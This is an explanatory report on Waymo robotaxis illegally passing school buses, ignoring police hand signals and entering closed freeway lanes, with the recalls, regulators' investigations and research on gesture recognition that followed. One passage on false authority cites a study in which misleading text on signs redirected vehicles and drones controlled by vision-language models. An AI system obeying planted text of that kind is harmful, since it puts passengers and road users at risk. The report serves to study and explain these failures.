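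Waymo's field monitoring detected the first known case on September 22, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then proceeded before the stop arm had retracted. The Atlanta maneuver happened the same day, but it is unclear whether the two were the same event, because Waymo gives no location and NHTSA describes the Atlanta car as having stopped. In October, engineers investigating a rise in such passes identified the behavior. On October 30 a safety committee decided not to wait for the next regular release to fix it, and Waymo installed the fix car by car between November 5 and November 17.

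The recall covers 3,067 vehicles. Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to the defect, all from September 25 to November 14, and reported no collisions.

Waymo also argued in the form that the sensors for detecting people stayed fully functional while a car drove past a bus. Those sensors help less at higher speeds. Braking hard on a dry road, a car going 5 mph stops in less than half a meter. At 20 mph it needs nearly six meters even with no reaction time, so it could hit a child who runs out five meters ahead, however good its sensors are. Cameras and lidar also can't see a child who is hidden behind the bus.

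### Passes that the defect does not explain

Austin has the best records of these events because its school district has cameras on all 519 of its buses (School Transportation News, *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*). The company that runs the cameras screens the footage and the district's police decide which cases broke the law, so people have checked the cases behind every count from Austin. The vehicle's registered owner then gets a citation in the mail.

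The violations began too early for the recall to explain all of them. According to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*, the cameras caught 19 violations between August 19, the first day of school, and November 14. NewsNation also dates the passes from the first week of school. The software release that Waymo blames is dated August 20, and most of the fleet did not have it until about four weeks later.

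A few cars may have received the release early, but Waymo dates the first known event resulting from the defect to September 22, so it does not attribute the August passes to the defect. Something else was already causing cars to pass buses. Waymo's wording also suggests this, since its engineers were studying "increased rates" of passing, which implies that some cars were passing buses before the increase.

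In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman argued that Waymo had a wider problem whether the behavior was old or new. If the cars had always passed stopped school buses, he asked, why had Waymo not known or not acted until the case became public? If a new release caused it, then the millions of safe miles behind Waymo's safety claims were driven by different software and were no guide to how the new version would behave around buses. The record suggests that an older problem caused the August passes and that the release then added a worse one.

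The videos KXAN reviewed also show more than one kind of failure. In some, a Waymo car stopped briefly and then drove round the bus seconds later, which fits the recall's account. In others, the car did not stop for the bus at all. Some cars drove past the first of the bus's two stop arms and then halted abruptly alongside the bus, short of the second. An error about whether the car was blocking the bus seems unlikely to explain this last pattern. Late recognition of the signals would easily explain it, though only Waymo's logs could confirm this.

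Kris Hafezizadeh, who runs transportation for the Austin school district, told School Transportation News that the cars treated a school bus like a stop sign. At a stop sign, a driver stops, checks that the way is clear and goes. A Waymo car did roughly this on South First Street on November 14, stopping while a student crossed in front of it, then accelerating while the student was still in the road with another lane to cross. Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), a letter from the district's lawyers, describes what appears to be the same incident, with the car continuing through a crosswalk and an intersection where all the other vehicles had stopped.

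Waymo told KXAN that in the incidents the district had identified, its cars proceeded cautiously when nobody was in their path. This was narrowly true on South First Street, where the student had already left the car's path. But the law protects the whole crossing, including the far lane and any child who comes after the first. Drivers elsewhere check that their path is clear before proceeding, but that check isn't enough when a school bus has its stop arm out.

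### Passes after the fix

In a letter dated November 20, the district's lawyers demanded that Waymo stop running its cars in Austin from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that they would obey the law. The lawyers wrote that five of the 19 passes had happened after November 5, when Waymo had assured the district by letter that software updates were in place.

Those five passes are weak evidence that the fix didn't work. The latest of the 19 passes happened on November 14, three days before Waymo finished installing the new software, so some or all of the five cars may still have had the old version. The five passes are better evidence that Waymo gave its assurance too early.

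Days later, on November 24, the head of NHTSA's defects office emailed Waymo to ask whether it had suspended service at those hours, whether it had a fix, and whether it planned a recall (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo's safety board decided on the recall on December 2. The company declined to suspend service and said it believed the update had already made its cars better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*.

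The cars kept passing stopped buses. FOX 7 Austin lists violations on December 11, 13 and 19 and on January 12, 2026, which brought the district's total to 24. Those four and the 19 from the fall add up to 23, so there was one more pass sometime between mid-November and December 11. The NTSB also reports a pass on January 14 that involved a bus on a special-needs route. Another followed on March 25 while children were boarding, and the NTSB added it to its investigation, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin*.

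All of these passes, except perhaps the earliest, happened after every affected car had the new software, so they are much stronger evidence than the five in November that the remedy was incomplete.

In its January statement, the district complained that the violations had continued after both the November update and the December recall. These were the same fix, since the recall was the formal report of software that Waymo had finished installing on November 17. Koopman wrote that Waymo seemed to have had two failed fixes, but he may have counted the same software twice. One fix that missed some of the causes reflects less badly on Waymo than two that failed outright, although the danger to children at the bus stops was the same.

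The district and Waymo tried to work on the problem together. In early December, Hafezizadeh offered the company a parking lot and seven buses from different manufacturers. Waymo brought two cars, and the tests lasted four hours. Afterwards, he said, "they had another two or three violations." Waymo told FOX 7 Austin in January that it had collected data with the district on "various light patterns and conditions" and was reviewing what it had learned. Waymo was presumably referring to the same session, and neither account includes the results.

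Those tests suggest that Waymo also suspected its cars of failing to recognize active signals. If the only problem had been a wrong decision about who was in whose way, the company would have had little reason to study how different buses flash their lights. A parking lot is a reasonable place to study that, but it has no oncoming traffic and no children hurrying across four lanes.

### The pass on East Oltorf Street

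The best documented pass after the fix did involve a failure to recognize the signals, and a person made the final mistake. At about 7:55 a.m. on January 12, a school bus stopped in the right westbound lane of East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up students. The street has two through-lanes in each direction, a left-turn lane for eastbound traffic and no median. The morning was clear and the road was dry. An empty Waymo car was heading east in the lane nearest the middle. The NTSB found from video that it was the first vehicle to stop.

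While the Waymo car was stopped, three passenger vehicles passed the bus in the other westbound lane. The Waymo car sent its remote assistance staff the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth passenger vehicle passed, heading east. Then an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car drove past the bus, whose stop arms were still out, and the vehicle behind it did the same. None of the six vehicles hit anyone.

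Nothing in the NTSB's account suggests that the car was trying to get out of the bus's way. It stopped correctly and stayed stopped until it received the answer to its prompt. The prompt was also about the one fact that mattered. But the system could not determine that fact itself, even though the light was good, the bus's red lights were flashing, and two stop arms were extended toward the traffic.

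The November fix could not have prevented this pass. It keeps a car stopped for a bus with active signals, but after the agent answered "No", the car had no basis for treating the signals as active. The reason for the agent's mistake is not yet known. Strobing lights are dark for part of each cycle, so a badly timed image might have misled the agent, but the stop arms should still have been visible. The agent may also have seen other traffic passing the bus. Four drivers had already passed it illegally before the agent replied, which made it look as if the signals were inactive.

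One bad answer from a remote helper can't settle whether remote helpers improve safety overall. NHTSA had already raised the issue before this pass, in a letter dated December 3, *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025). It asked Waymo to describe the role of remote assistance around stopped school buses and the criteria by which the ADS or a remote worker may decide that a car can go ahead. Waymo's answer was due on January 20, eight days after the pass on East Oltorf Street.

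### The recall query and the conflicting counts

On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether an earlier recall fixed the defect. The query, RQ26006, covers 2,895 Waymo vehicles, nearly three quarters of the company's cars (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées*, 2026). NHTSA found that most of the incidents it had identified came after Waymo completed the fix. It will now assess whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). The query replaces the investigation that began with the Atlanta bus, and it could lead NHTSA to demand a new or wider recall.

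Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements around school buses and had received no citations since March. NHTSA's finding and Waymo's reply can both be true, but both are hard to check because the public counts measure different things. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), an article based on the filing, notes that the agency marked the total as confidential. The filing lists only eight citations from the Austin district. An opinion column, School Transportation News' *intersection of autonomous vehicles and school buses*, reports 25 violations in Austin.

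| Count | Where it appears | Period | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | NewsNation | August to October 2025 | Passes recorded by Austin's bus cameras |
| 12 | NHTSA recall report | September 25 to November 14, 2025 | Citations that Waymo linked to the defect |
| 19 | Austin ISD | August 19 to November 14, 2025 | Passes recorded by Austin's bus cameras |
| 24 | FOX 7 Austin | August 2025 to January 12, 2026 | Austin stop-arm violations |
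| 25 | School Transportation News | About seven months | Austin violations |
| 8 | Bot Mutiny | Not given | Austin citations listed in the recall query |
| 6 | Claims Journal | Not given | Violations recorded by Atlanta's public schools |

Most of the Austin figures are consistent when put in date order. The cameras had recorded 12 passes by October and seven more by mid-November, making 19. FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times* reported the 20th. The three December passes and the one on January 12 bring the total to 24, and the column's figure of 25 is right if it includes the January 14 pass. Adding the March 25 pass gives 26, which is a minimum because the press may not have reported every pass. News stories in November 2026 still used the year-old figure of 19.

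The two counts of 12 refer to different sets of passes. The district's 12 run from August to October, while Waymo's 12 run from late September to mid-November. If all of Waymo's 12 citations came from Austin, seven of the district's first 19 passes had some cause other than the defect covered by the recall.

Public information is not enough to reconcile NHTSA's eight citations with the other figures. The filing lists them under "other" incidents, and the number of incidents Waymo itself reported is confidential, so the missing Austin cases may be among those. If NHTSA's total includes all 19 passes from before the fix, at least 20 incidents must have happened after it to make up a majority. That would be about three times the seven or so known from Austin, and the rest would have happened in other cities or gone without a citation.

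The fix could still have helped even though most of the incidents came after it. The period before it, counted from the start of the school year, lasted three months, and the period after it almost a year. NHTSA also asked Waymo about a wider range of behavior than the recall covers, including passing a bus whose stop arm has only begun to extend. In Austin the rate clearly fell. The district was counting about 1.5 passes a week in the fall of 2025, and the known passes from then until late March averaged roughly one every two school weeks.

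If Waymo is right that it has had no citations since March, that would be a further real improvement. There were about 20 weeks of school between the end of March and early November, and at the previous winter's rate, Austin's cameras would have recorded around ten more passes in that time. But the claim is most informative about Austin, where cameras record passes automatically. Koopman points out that reports from Atlanta depend on someone happening to see the car, so a pass there can go unrecorded and bring no citation.

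Calculating an exact failure rate also requires knowing how often the cars meet a stopped school bus. NHTSA asked Waymo for that number in the December 2025 letter. With it, the agency could work out whether the cars had become safer around buses or had just met fewer of them.

The NTSB is also examining these events. It cannot order a recall, but it can determine a probable cause and recommend changes to the whole industry. Its preliminary report of March 2026 did not determine a cause, and the investigation was still running in November. Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months, which would put it in 2027 or early 2028. Among other things, the investigators will have to establish what the agent in Michigan could see when answering "No".

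## Why do driverless cars have trouble following directions from people on the road?

Directions from people vary more than the stop arm on a school bus, which looks much the same on every bus and always means stop. A person directing traffic may wear a full uniform or a muddy jacket, may signal with an arm, a flashlight, a shout or a parked car, and may want drivers to do something the signs forbid. Most human drivers work out what the person wants within a second or two, but driverless cars have often failed to. Waymo recalled its whole fleet in November 2026 partly for that reason.

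### From a moving arm to an order

Suppose a police officer at an intersection with a working traffic light waves a line of cars through on red. A driver has to notice the signal, decide whether it applies to their car, judge the officer's authority, understand the instruction, and work out which traffic rule it overrides. Mistakes at different steps can look the same to an onlooker. A driverless car that stays still may have failed to detect the wave, interpreted it as meant for the next lane, or failed to recognize the person as an officer. Or it may have got all of that right but still treated the red light as binding.

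The signal is hard to notice because people on a street move their arms all the time. The meaning is usually in a movement that lasts several seconds, and a single image may show only a person with one arm out. A system that keeps only each pedestrian's position and speed discards the signal before any later stage can use it.

Whether a signal applies to a car depends on where the car is and where it is going. The 1968 Convention on Road Traffic, which binds most European countries but not the United States, recommends standard meanings for officials' gestures. An arm raised upright tells everyone to stop, except drivers who are too close to stop safely and those already in the intersection. Arms held out horizontally stop only the traffic that would cross the line of the arms, so a driverless car has to compare the direction of the arms with its own route to know whether to stop.

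The Convention also requires officials who direct traffic to be easy to identify at a distance, by night and by day. But in an emergency, the person directing traffic may be a firefighter without a helmet, a tow-truck driver or a neighbor who got there first. A person's authority may also apply only in one place. A construction worker with a stop paddle can hold traffic at the roadworks but has no authority to wave cars through a red light two blocks away.

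Hand signals are hard for a driverless car to interpret because people don't all use the same ones. Chinese traffic police have a set of eight, including signals for turning left, changing lanes and pulling over. American officers often improvise, and a circling forearm can mean go on, hurry up or turn round. Human drivers work out the meaning from what the officer could plausibly want, given what else is on the road, such as a wreck, a fire engine or a queue of cars.

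The last step caused trouble on Interstate 280 in Woodside, California, when a grass fire closed the freeway in both directions one late August afternoon. According to the Mountain View Voice, Highway Patrol officers escorted stranded southbound drivers the wrong way back up the freeway to an exit. An officer had to take over one stranded vehicle, a Waymo car carrying one person. Any sensible engineer would make the rule about which way to drive on a freeway close to absolute, but the officers' instruction suspended it until the exit. The rule against hitting people still applied. A driver has to work all of this out from a few gestures and an escort.

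### Traffic lights and officers in Austin

Lieutenant William White of the Austin police told council members in April 2026 that driverless cars had been struggling to obey people directing traffic since July 2023. He said the cars were "complying more with traffic signals than they are with the officers", The Austin Chronicle reported.

Section 544.004 of the Texas Transportation Code requires drivers to comply with traffic-control devices, such as lights and signs, unless a traffic or police officer directs otherwise.

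A traffic light is much easier for a machine to follow than an officer. The light hangs in a place that the car's map can record, has a few possible states, and applies to known lanes, none of which is true of an officer. If the software gives more weight to its reading of the light than to its reading of the officer, it will follow the light whenever the two conflict, which is the only time the officer's direction makes a difference. White's description fits this explanation, although only the companies' logs could confirm it.

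White was giving a professional judgment, not a measurement. The city's public dashboard had logged 248 reports about driverless cars since 2023, but city officials do not verify them, and they cover collisions, near misses and stalled vehicles as well as cars ignoring police directions. The reports do not show how often driverless cars fail to follow hand signals.

Waymo's own filings are stronger evidence. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the company filed two recalls in November 2026, one of them for cars that failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. That recall appears to cover all 4,488 cars Waymo runs. In a statement quoted in The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*, Waymo said the recall improves how its cars handle "intersections with manual traffic control". The company had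 updated the software for this fault before it filed the recall.

Failing to *stay* stopped suggests that the cars registered the officer's signal, or at least halted for some reason, and then moved off before the officer released them. Waymo's cars had made the same kind of mistake at school buses. An order to stop lasts until the person who gave it ends it, but an officer who has stopped one line of cars may lower their arm and start waving to another line. A system that checks for a raised hand at each moment will no longer detect one. If the traffic light then turns green, everything the system can measure favors driving on.

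At Sixth and Guadalupe in March 2026, the cars had made the opposite error, staying put while officers waved them on. Unreliable reading of people can explain both failures, but a general bias toward caution or boldness can't.

Driverless cars can follow police officers' directions at least some of the time. In early 2019 Waymo released footage of one of its cars obeying an officer's hand signals at an Arizona intersection where the traffic lights had gone dark. The outage made the task easier in one important way, because there was no working light that could conflict with the officer's signals.

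### Closed lanes and a traffic break in California

In 2026, Waymo's cars on California's freeways disregarded directions that people had given without using hand signals. Road crews use cones and signs to close a lane, and patrol officers close a freeway with their cars.

In May, San Francisco resident Elliot Slade was about five minutes into a Waymo ride along Highway 101 when the car came to a construction zone. "It went through the cones and then sped up straight away", Slade recalled in ABC7 Los Angeles' *California passenger stuck inside self-driving Waymo car through construction zone* (2026), and police followed the car. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) dates that month's construction-zone incidents to May 18. Waymo stopped its freeway rides nationwide and reported a safety defect on June 12. The federal acknowledgment, NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and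 Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026), puts the number of affected vehicles at 3,871.

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo named two causes that could act separately or together. A car might fail to recognize the construction zone. It might also enter the zone by "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards". The second cause closely resembles the school bus defect, in which a sensible rule about keeping out of the way overrode a rule about staying stopped. On a busy freeway, a closed lane is often the emptiest space available, so a car avoiding a swerving truck has a strong reason to move into it, and the only reason not to is that the cones mark the lane as closed.

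Waymo resumed freeway rides in late July. According to *Waymos Get Kicked Off California Freeways Again After Viral Incident on I-280* (Barmann, 2026), the company said it had updated its software for construction zones, including "advanced scene recognition". Rivers reports from the new recall documents that Waymo's cars still had eight closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6, and three more on November 9. The eight presumably include the three cars that entered the closure near Burlingame on November 5. Eleven incidents in 40 days show that the summer's fix was incomplete, though it may have helped.

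The most widely seen incident happened on Friday, November 6, on northbound Interstate 280 near John Daly Boulevard. Highway Patrol officers were holding back traffic so that debris could be cleared from the road, according to Potter's *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*. In a traffic break like this, patrol cars typically weave across all the lanes so that nobody can overtake. Drivers get no written sign and often no hand signal, so they have to infer from how the police are driving that they must stay behind.

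Potter writes that the Waymo car edged toward an opening near the patrol cars and hesitated, and an officer swerved into the gap before it could get through. Other officers also moved their cars to block it, and it then stopped trying to pass and stayed in the stopped traffic. Barmann describes the same video more harshly, saying the car tried to blast past two patrol cars in the fast lane and then quickly maneuvered around the one that swerved. Maxwell (2026), in *Waymo Tailgates, Tries to Pass CHP Blockade In SF*, notes that it switched on its turn signal, and Rivers says that it drove briefly onto the shoulder. The accounts agree that the car tried to pass, but differ mainly on how fast and aggressively it did so.

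The turn signal suggests that the car was treating the patrol cars as slow traffic. Signaling and moving into a free lane is normally the right way to pass a slow vehicle. Barmann asks whether the car can recognize police whose lights aren't flashing. If the car missed the police, it needs better perception, but if it recognized them and still tried to pass, it needs a way to identify and respond to a traffic break. Nobody has published the log that would show which happened.

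The Highway Patrol told reporters that it had no contact with Waymo before or after the incident. As far as it knows, no remote worker or phone call played a part. Officers stopped the car by putting their own vehicles in front of it, which was the only option they had.

That is a dangerous way for an officer to enforce an order. During an earlier traffic break on the same freeway, to clear a leaf blower from the road, a Tesla failed to yield and hit a Highway Patrol officer on a motorcycle. CBS News' *CHP motorcycle officer injured in crash with Tesla on Highway 280* reports that the officer, whose emergency lights were on, was thrown from the motorcycle and suffered major injuries. It is not known whether a person or driver-assistance software was controlling the Tesla at the time, but the crash shows the risk to officers when a driver doesn't treat a traffic break as an order.

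The DMV's freeway ban took effect on November 11 and became public on November 17. The DMV based its finding of an "imminent hazard" on the construction-zone incursions, but its spokesperson, Jonathan Groveman, told KQED that the traffic break also contributed to the order (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*).

Waymo then took its cars off freeways in all five areas where it had been offering freeway rides: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). According to Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, the company is still testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel, and it called the episodes "largely isolated incidents". That description is hard to reconcile with eleven incidents in 40 days, although each one may have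 been a rare event for any single car.

To return to California freeways, Waymo must give the DMV evidence that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other freeway situations. The department will review the evidence and can keep the ban if it finds remaining faults. *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) sets out these terms. The department has not announced a timetable or a pass mark. Ordinary driving would produce evidence slowly because a car can go a long way without meeting a traffic break, so staged tests with real patrol cars would probably be more informative.

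Waymo's second November recall covers the closed lanes. At the end of the month it still had only an interim remedy, which is to keep the cars off freeways. News reports disagree about how many vehicles the recall covers. The Machine Record mentions a press figure of 3,871, but that is the total from June, when the recall covered only cars with Waymo's fifth-generation system. Rivers' figure of 4,488 includes the sixth generation and is more likely to be right.

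Driverless cars are about to have more encounters with officers and road crews. Maxwell cites a Reuters report that Waymo plans to expand from about 4,000 cars to 20,000 in 14 months. If each car kept receiving and misreading directions at the present rate, failures would increase fivefold.

### Tests of gesture recognition

Researchers had taught computers to read traffic police gestures well under controlled conditions long before these incidents. *Visual Recognition of Traffic Police Gestures with Convolutional Pose Machine and Handcrafted Features* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) describes a system for recognizing the eight Chinese police gestures. The researchers collected about two hours of video containing 3,354 gestures. Their system located the officer's joints in each frame, calculated features such as limb angles, and passed the sequence to a neural network that retained information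 from earlier frames. It recognized about 91 percent of the gestures.

Wiederer, Bouazizi and colleagues (2020) took a similar approach in *Traffic Control Gesture Recognition for Autonomous Vehicles*. They noted that existing driving datasets had almost no examples of such gestures, and recorded 250 sequences of actors directing traffic, each 16 to 90 seconds long. The data consist of three-dimensional skeletons, and the task is to classify the gesture at every moment. This is closer to what a car needs to do, because it must detect when an order begins and ends.

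Both tasks leave out most of what a car has to do on the road. The computer is given someone known to be directing traffic and chooses the gesture from a fixed list. It doesn't have to pick the officer out of a crowd, decide which lane the officer is addressing, or notice that the person in the vest is a prankster. A skeleton doesn't even show whether the person is wearing a uniform. A system that reads standard gestures with a score of 91 percent could therefore still do much worse at an intersection in Austin.

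Vision-language models, which take in images and answer in text, could cover more of the steps because they can describe the person and the surroundings as well as the arms. In *Can Vision-Language Models Understand and Interpret Dynamic Gestures from Pedestrians?*, Bossen, Møgelmose and Greer (2025) tested several that had no special training for the task. They made two small video datasets, one of acted gestures and one of gestures filmed in real traffic. The gestures include formal ones, such as an order to stop or reverse, and informal ones, such as hailing a ride.

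The researchers compared the models' descriptions with descriptions by human experts and found an average similarity below 0.59, where 1 would mean identical in meaning. They also used the descriptions to sort the gestures into classes and measured the result with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both missed gestures and false alarms. The models' descriptions scored between 0.14 and 0.39, compared with 0.70 for the experts'.

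Even the experts' descriptions scored well below 1, because careful descriptions of the movement still lost information or left ambiguity. The same problem may explain part of the models' shortfall, since a sentence such as "a man moves his hand from side to side" could describe a greeting, a refusal or an instruction to go round. A system that works directly from the video, without first putting the movement into words, might avoid that loss.

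Bossen and colleagues concluded that none of the models interpreted traffic gestures reliably enough to be trusted. That was a fair conclusion about the models available in early 2025, but general models have improved a great deal since, so the scores probably understate what the best ones can do at the end of 2026. The datasets are public, so anyone can repeat the test.

### False authority

A car that obeys people more readily will also obey more people who have no right to direct it. Some of them only want to play with it, others have a grievance, and a few want to harm the passengers.

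In July 2023, a San Francisco group called Safe Street Rebel protested the expansion of robotaxis by putting traffic cones on the hoods of driverless cars. The cars stopped until someone removed the cones. The software may have treated the cones as an official closure, or it may have stopped the cars only because an unexplained object was pressed against the sensors. A human driver would have got out and removed the cone, because a cone's authority depends on who placed it and where.

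A person can stop a driverless car by standing in front of it, without pretending to have any authority. In 2024, two men in San Francisco blocked a Waymo car this way while they pestered the woman inside for her phone number. The car was right not to run them over, but stopping for a person isn't always safe for the passenger.

In *CHAI*, Burbano and colleagues (2025) found that misleading text on signs could also change the behavior of drones and vehicles controlled by vision-language models, both in simulations and on a small robotic car. A model that reads a hand-painted "road closed" sign correctly may treat any other text in view as an instruction too, unless its designers have trained it to take into account who put the text there. The result doesn't show that such a sign would mislead a commercial robotaxi, which also relies on maps, lidar and fixed rules. But it does show that a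 system that reads instructions correctly can still be misled if it can't judge the authority behind them.

### When should a car obey?

No test of authority will be perfect, so a car has to act on a probability. Let *p* be the probability that an order is real, which here means that the person has authority, the order applies to this car, and the car has read it correctly. Let *R* be the cost of ignoring a real order and *F* the cost of obeying a false one. Obeying is better on average when

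*p* × *R* > (1 − *p*) × *F*.

Moving every term with *p* to the left gives *p* × (*R* + *F*) > *F*, so the car should obey when *p* is greater than *F* / (*R* + *F*).

Suppose someone on a quiet street raises a hand to stop the car. Ignoring a real order could take the car into a crime scene, while obeying a false one would delay the passenger by a minute. If we rate the first mistake as 10 times as bad as the second, the car should stop whenever the chance that the order is real is above 1/11, or about 9 percent. It should therefore stop even if it is 90 percent sure that the order is not real.

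When a person tells the car to go, obeying a false order can be worse than ignoring a real one. If a stranger waves the car through a red light at a junction where it can't see the cross traffic, obeying a false order could cause a crash, while ignoring a real one may only cause a delay. If the crash is counted as 10 times as bad as the delay, the threshold for obeying rises to a probability of 10/11, or about 91 percent, that the order is real. The car may therefore be right to obey a gesture when it means stop, but not when the same person uses the same gesture to mean go.

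| Order | Cost of ignoring a real order | Cost of obeying a false order | Obey if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop on a quiet street | 10 | 1 | 9% |
| Stop in a fast freeway lane | 10 | 5 | 33% |
| Go through a red light, cross traffic hidden | 1 | 10 | 91% |
| Go through a red light, junction visibly clear | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Go, cross traffic hidden, ambulance waiting behind | 10 | 10 | 50% |
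| Go, junction visibly clear, ambulance waiting behind | 10 | 1 | 9% |

The harms assumed here are all illustrative, but they show that a car should not always be warier of an order to go than of an order to stop. Ignoring a real order to go does more harm when an ambulance is waiting behind the car, and obeying a false one does less when the car has a clear view of the junction. If both are true, the threshold for obeying is as low as for an ordinary order to stop. At Sixth and Guadalupe, ambulances were waiting and police officers and firefighters were giving the signals, so the cars should have gone unless the crowd made it dangerous to move at all.

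The high thresholds are hard to meet because *p* combines several judgments. If a car is 95 percent sure of the person's authority, 95 percent sure that the order applies to it, and 95 percent sure that it has understood the order, and the three errors are independent, *p* is only about 86 percent. That is more than enough to justify stopping, but too low to justify driving through a red light when the car can't see cross traffic.

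Evidence in the scene can raise *p* quickly. If only one in 20 people who wave at a driverless car is really directing traffic, and a reflective vest is 30 times as common among those who are, then seeing a vest raises *p* from 5 percent to about 61 percent. If a patrol car with flashing lights behind the person is ten times as common at real scenes, seeing one as well raises *p* to about 94 percent, provided that the two clues are independent. Good evidence of authority is hard to fake. An impostor can buy a vest for a few dollars but will have more trouble getting a patrol car.

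Pranksters complicate the calculation because they respond to the cars' behavior. If people learn that any raised hand stops a robotaxi, more of them will try it, and a smaller share of the orders will be real. Stopping for a false order also does much more harm when the person in the road wants to rob the passenger. A threshold for obeying that worked well in the first year could work badly in the third, so a company would have to keep adjusting it using records of which orders turned out to be real.

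A car can also partly follow a direction. When someone waves it into a junction, it can creep forward until it sees the cross traffic before committing to cross, so a mistake is less dangerous. Creeping doesn't help at a traffic break, where the car shouldn't move forward at all, or in front of an ambulance that needs the lane immediately. In those cases the car needs better evidence of who is giving the order, such as an authenticated electronic message from the police.

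## What is missing from a driving system's model of the world?

A car can estimate the chance that an order is real only if its software represents the order. One common explanation for the failures at arrests, bus stops and closed lanes is that the software often doesn't. On this view, driverless cars model the street accurately as a physical place but capture almost nothing of what the people in it are doing.

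Engineers use the term "world model" for two things. It can mean a system's internal representation of its surroundings and how they will change, which is the sense that matters at an arrest. *Embodied AI Agents* (2025) defines a physical world model in roughly this way. The term can also mean a generative model trained to predict or simulate scenes. Waymo has used it in both senses. Its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) calls the large neural network behind its driving software a world model, while Waymo (2026) used the name "Waymo World Model" for a simulator that produces artificial camera and lidar data.

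The hypothesis is that driving systems represent where things are and how they will move, but not what kind of event is taking place. If so, a film shoot and an arrest with the same positions and speeds would produce the same internal state in the car's software. A car driving through an arrest would not prove the hypothesis, because its software could have represented the arrest correctly but given more weight to something else.

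The claim is too strong to apply to every driving system. Waymo's 2025 account describes a vision-language model in its system that can send a signal prompting the car to turn round or take another route when a vehicle is on fire ahead, even if the lanes are clear. A fire is mainly a physical hazard, so this example shows only that the software can represent more than free space. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) adds a social case, in which an officer gives hand signals at a collision and the model supplies "hints" about the scene. Waymo gives no success rate for either case, and three months later it recalled its fleet over police hand signals. So the software represents some of what is going on, but unreliably. Information about what a scene means can be lost at each stage between the sensors and the steering.

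### Object lists and emergency lights

In *Driverless cars can cause chaos on roads*, Brown (2024) attributes the loss to the categories that perception uses. Brown, who studies human-computer interaction at Stockholm University, writes that driving systems sort the world into categories such as cars, cyclists, pedestrians and trucks. They label every human shape a pedestrian, whether the person is marching in a demonstration or running after a bus.

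This follows from how detectors are usually built. Engineers choose a list of classes, people label the objects in many images, and a neural network learns to reproduce the labels. Any difference between two members of the same class is lost unless another output records it. With the list Brown describes, the officers and the suspect at an arrest are all labeled as pedestrians. A class for police officers would help, but a class for suspects would not help much, because the evidence that someone is a suspect is how other people are standing around them. A guest on the podcast The Deep View similarly said that the real breakdown is in seeing everything in a scene together and knowing almost at once what to do.

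Brown's description fits older systems best. According to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Waymo started with many specialized models, such as one for detecting pedestrians and another for telling when a light turns green, and gradually moved to fewer and larger ones. Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are going further, with single networks that take in raw sensor data and output steering commands. No fixed list forces such a network to discard a man's posture, but it will learn to use the posture only if doing so improves its results in training.

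A driving system can also fail to detect the object itself. *PaniCar* (Feldman, Shams and colleagues, 2025), a study led from Ben-Gurion University in Israel, tested how flashing emergency lights affect object detectors. A detector gives each object a confidence score between 0 and 1, and the software ignores anything that scores below a chosen threshold. The researchers used the front camera of a Tesla Model 3 to film a parked car for 15 seconds with its emergency lights off and 15 seconds with them on, then ran four widely used detectors on every frame.

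The scores stayed above 0.9 with the lights off but fluctuated with them on, at times falling below 0.4 for three of the detectors. In one pair of frames, one detector scored the car at 0.98 without the lights and 0.03 with them. In a separate recording, the scores rose and fell about 1.3 times a second, which matched the flash rate the researchers measured with a light sensor.

Red and blue lights together pushed one detector's score below 0.4 in a fifth of the frames, while blue lights alone had little effect on it. The effect was worse in the dark, where the same detector's lowest score was 0.59, compared with 0.95 in bright light. Tracking software, which links detections from one frame to the next, did not make up for the losses.

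Police and ambulance crews turn on their emergency lights so that drivers will notice their vehicles, but the lights made the vehicles harder for the detectors to find. Feldman and colleagues studied this because of 16 crashes in which Teslas using the Autopilot driver-assistance system hit parked emergency vehicles. They had no access to Tesla's detectors, so they could not show that the lights caused those crashes.

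The result applies only partly to robotaxis. A Waymo car also has lidar and radar, which measure the distance to a patrol car even when the camera image flares, so it is unlikely to miss the vehicle entirely. But lidar and radar do not register flashing colored lights, so flare could still hide the Waymo's best clue that the patrol car is on duty. The study does not explain the Los Angeles arrest, where the taxi apparently detected the police vehicles and found a way around them.

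### Predictions learned from ordinary traffic

Prediction models learn mostly from recorded traffic, nearly all of which is ordinary. *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving*, a set of Waymo slides by Vanhoucke, describes one such model, MotionLM, which learns to predict each road user's next small movement, much as a language model learns to predict the next word. According to the slides, predicting well is not the same as driving well, so people rank the model's outputs and engineers use the rankings to tune it. The slides' labels suggest that before tuning the simulated cars came too close to pedestrians and to the vehicles in front, and that afterwards they yielded and stopped more like human drivers.

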